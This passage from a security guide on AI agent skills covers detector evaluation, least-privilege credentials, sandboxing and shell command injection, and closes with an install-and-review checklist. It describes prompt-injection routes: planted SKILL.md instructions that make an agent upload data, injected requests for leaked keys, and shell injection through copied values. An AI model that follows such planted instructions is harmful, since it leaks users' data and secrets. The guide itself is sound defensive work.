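The solver handled networks of 1,000 skills and dependencies in a median of 27 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But most of the evaluation tests how well SkillFortify recognises malicious skills. On 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and reached an F1 score of 96.15%, which corresponds to missing 20 of the malicious skills.

SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.1%. Half the skills in this test were malicious, whereas a real registry has so few malicious skills that most alarms would be false at a 1.1% rate. The tool's developer also created the benchmark, and a language model generated part of the benchmark's malicious material. One of SkillFortify's two detection methods tracks how information moves through a skill, but it found nothing that simple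 pattern matching had missed.

SkillFortify also offers a mathematical guarantee, within its model of how skills behave, that a skill it approves can't exceed its declared permissions. This would limit a hijacked receipt sorter that tried to access the network without declared permission. It would not stop a mail extension from adding a hidden recipient, because the extension already has permission to send email.

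This evaluation doesn't measure whether a skill lockfile prevents harm in use. Even without the guarantee or the trust score, a file of exact versions and fingerprints lets a user see what has changed since the last review.

### Limiting what a bad version can do

Some malicious changes will get past every check, so it matters what the extension can access. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends treating the agent itself as untrusted code, because it has the developer's privileges and loads material from strangers.

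The best first step is to give each extension its own account or access key, with only the rights it needs, so the user can revoke it without disrupting anything else. Those rights should be limited outside the extension, because its own limits can fail. The read-only limit in Anthropic's archived PostgreSQL server failed, but the database would still have refused any changes if the user had connected the server through a read-only account.

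Separate keys also help when a non-malicious skill handles secrets badly. If a script prints a key, the key enters the model's context, where a later planted instruction may request it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, a study of ClawHub, confirmed 22 skills that print a real secret and estimated about 125 more.

The user can also limit a skill's access to files and the network. The same researchers examined 264 skills with an exploitable flaw in their own code, and in 46% the code both reads a secret and uses the network. An attacker who takes over such a skill can use that access to steal the secret. Blocking either kind of access would usually prevent the theft. Receipt-sorter needs to read one folder and write to another, and it needs no network access once its libraries are installed. If it looks up exchange rates, the user can allow access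 to that one service.

These restrictions have to apply to the agent as well as the script. If only extract.py runs in a sandbox, the agent could still follow instructions in a malicious SKILL.md to upload the spreadsheet with another tool.

Approval prompts can catch actions that these limits allow. They work best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as sending data to a new address, deleting files or installing software. A user who has to approve every file the agent opens may soon stop reading the prompts. GitHub Copilot now offers a compromise, described in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026). A language model checks each request to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Requests that it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. This should leave fewer prompts to read, but the model can make mistakes,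 so it shouldn't be the only protection for valuable credentials.

### Starting programs without a shell

The way an agent starts a skill's script can also create a serious security risk. Many agents pass a command as one line of text to a shell, a program that interprets the line before running it. If the agent copies a value from a stranger's document into that line, the shell may treat part of the value as a second command. That command can run before the skill's own code starts, so writing the skill safely doesn't prevent the problem.

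The ClawHub researchers tested this on a live agent with harmless planted commands, using 200 skills that their scanner had flagged. The agent ran the planted command in 97 cases, which the researchers then repeated in two ways. When the agent used a shell as before, 92 of the attacks worked again (94.8%). When it started the program directly and passed each value as plain text, 10 did (10.3%). In all ten, the skill's own code had a confirmed flaw that ran the text as a command.

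The improvement required no changes to the skills. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the share of successful attacks may be quite different with current agents. In a smaller trial, the stronger GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code but still passed on ones that looked like ordinary data. The comparison between the two ways of starting a program is more likely to hold for other models, because a shell interprets the line the same way whichever model wrote it.

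Most users can't make this change, because it depends on how the agent's developers built its tools. Agents also use shells for legitimate work, such as combining several programs. If a product offers direct program calls, they are the better setting for skills that handle text from strangers. They don't make a malicious skill safe, because its script can start its own shell.

### A short installation and review procedure

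1. Update the agent itself. Choose an exact version of the extension that has been public for at least seven days, unless a newer one repairs a known flaw. Scan it before pinning.

2. Save a copy of the files together with the repository address, the commit hash and a lockfile for all packages. For an MCP server, also save the tool descriptions and the host name.

3. Give the extension its own credentials and access only to the folders and services it needs. Try it first on data that would do no harm if it leaked.

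4. After installation, compare the installed commit or fingerprint with the saved one. Turn off automatic updates if the product allows it, and follow the advisories for the extension and its main dependencies.

5. When a new version appears, read the differences from the saved copy. A corrected spelling mistake needs no further work. Treat a new owner, host, dependency, permission or outside link as a new installation, and repeat the relevant checks before accepting it.

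6. Scan the saved dependency list again every month, even if nothing has changed, because new advisories may apply to old versions. A company can automate this and run it daily.

7. Every three months, remove extensions that nobody uses and cancel their credentials. For the rest, check whether the maintainer is still active and whether the extension still needs all its permissions.
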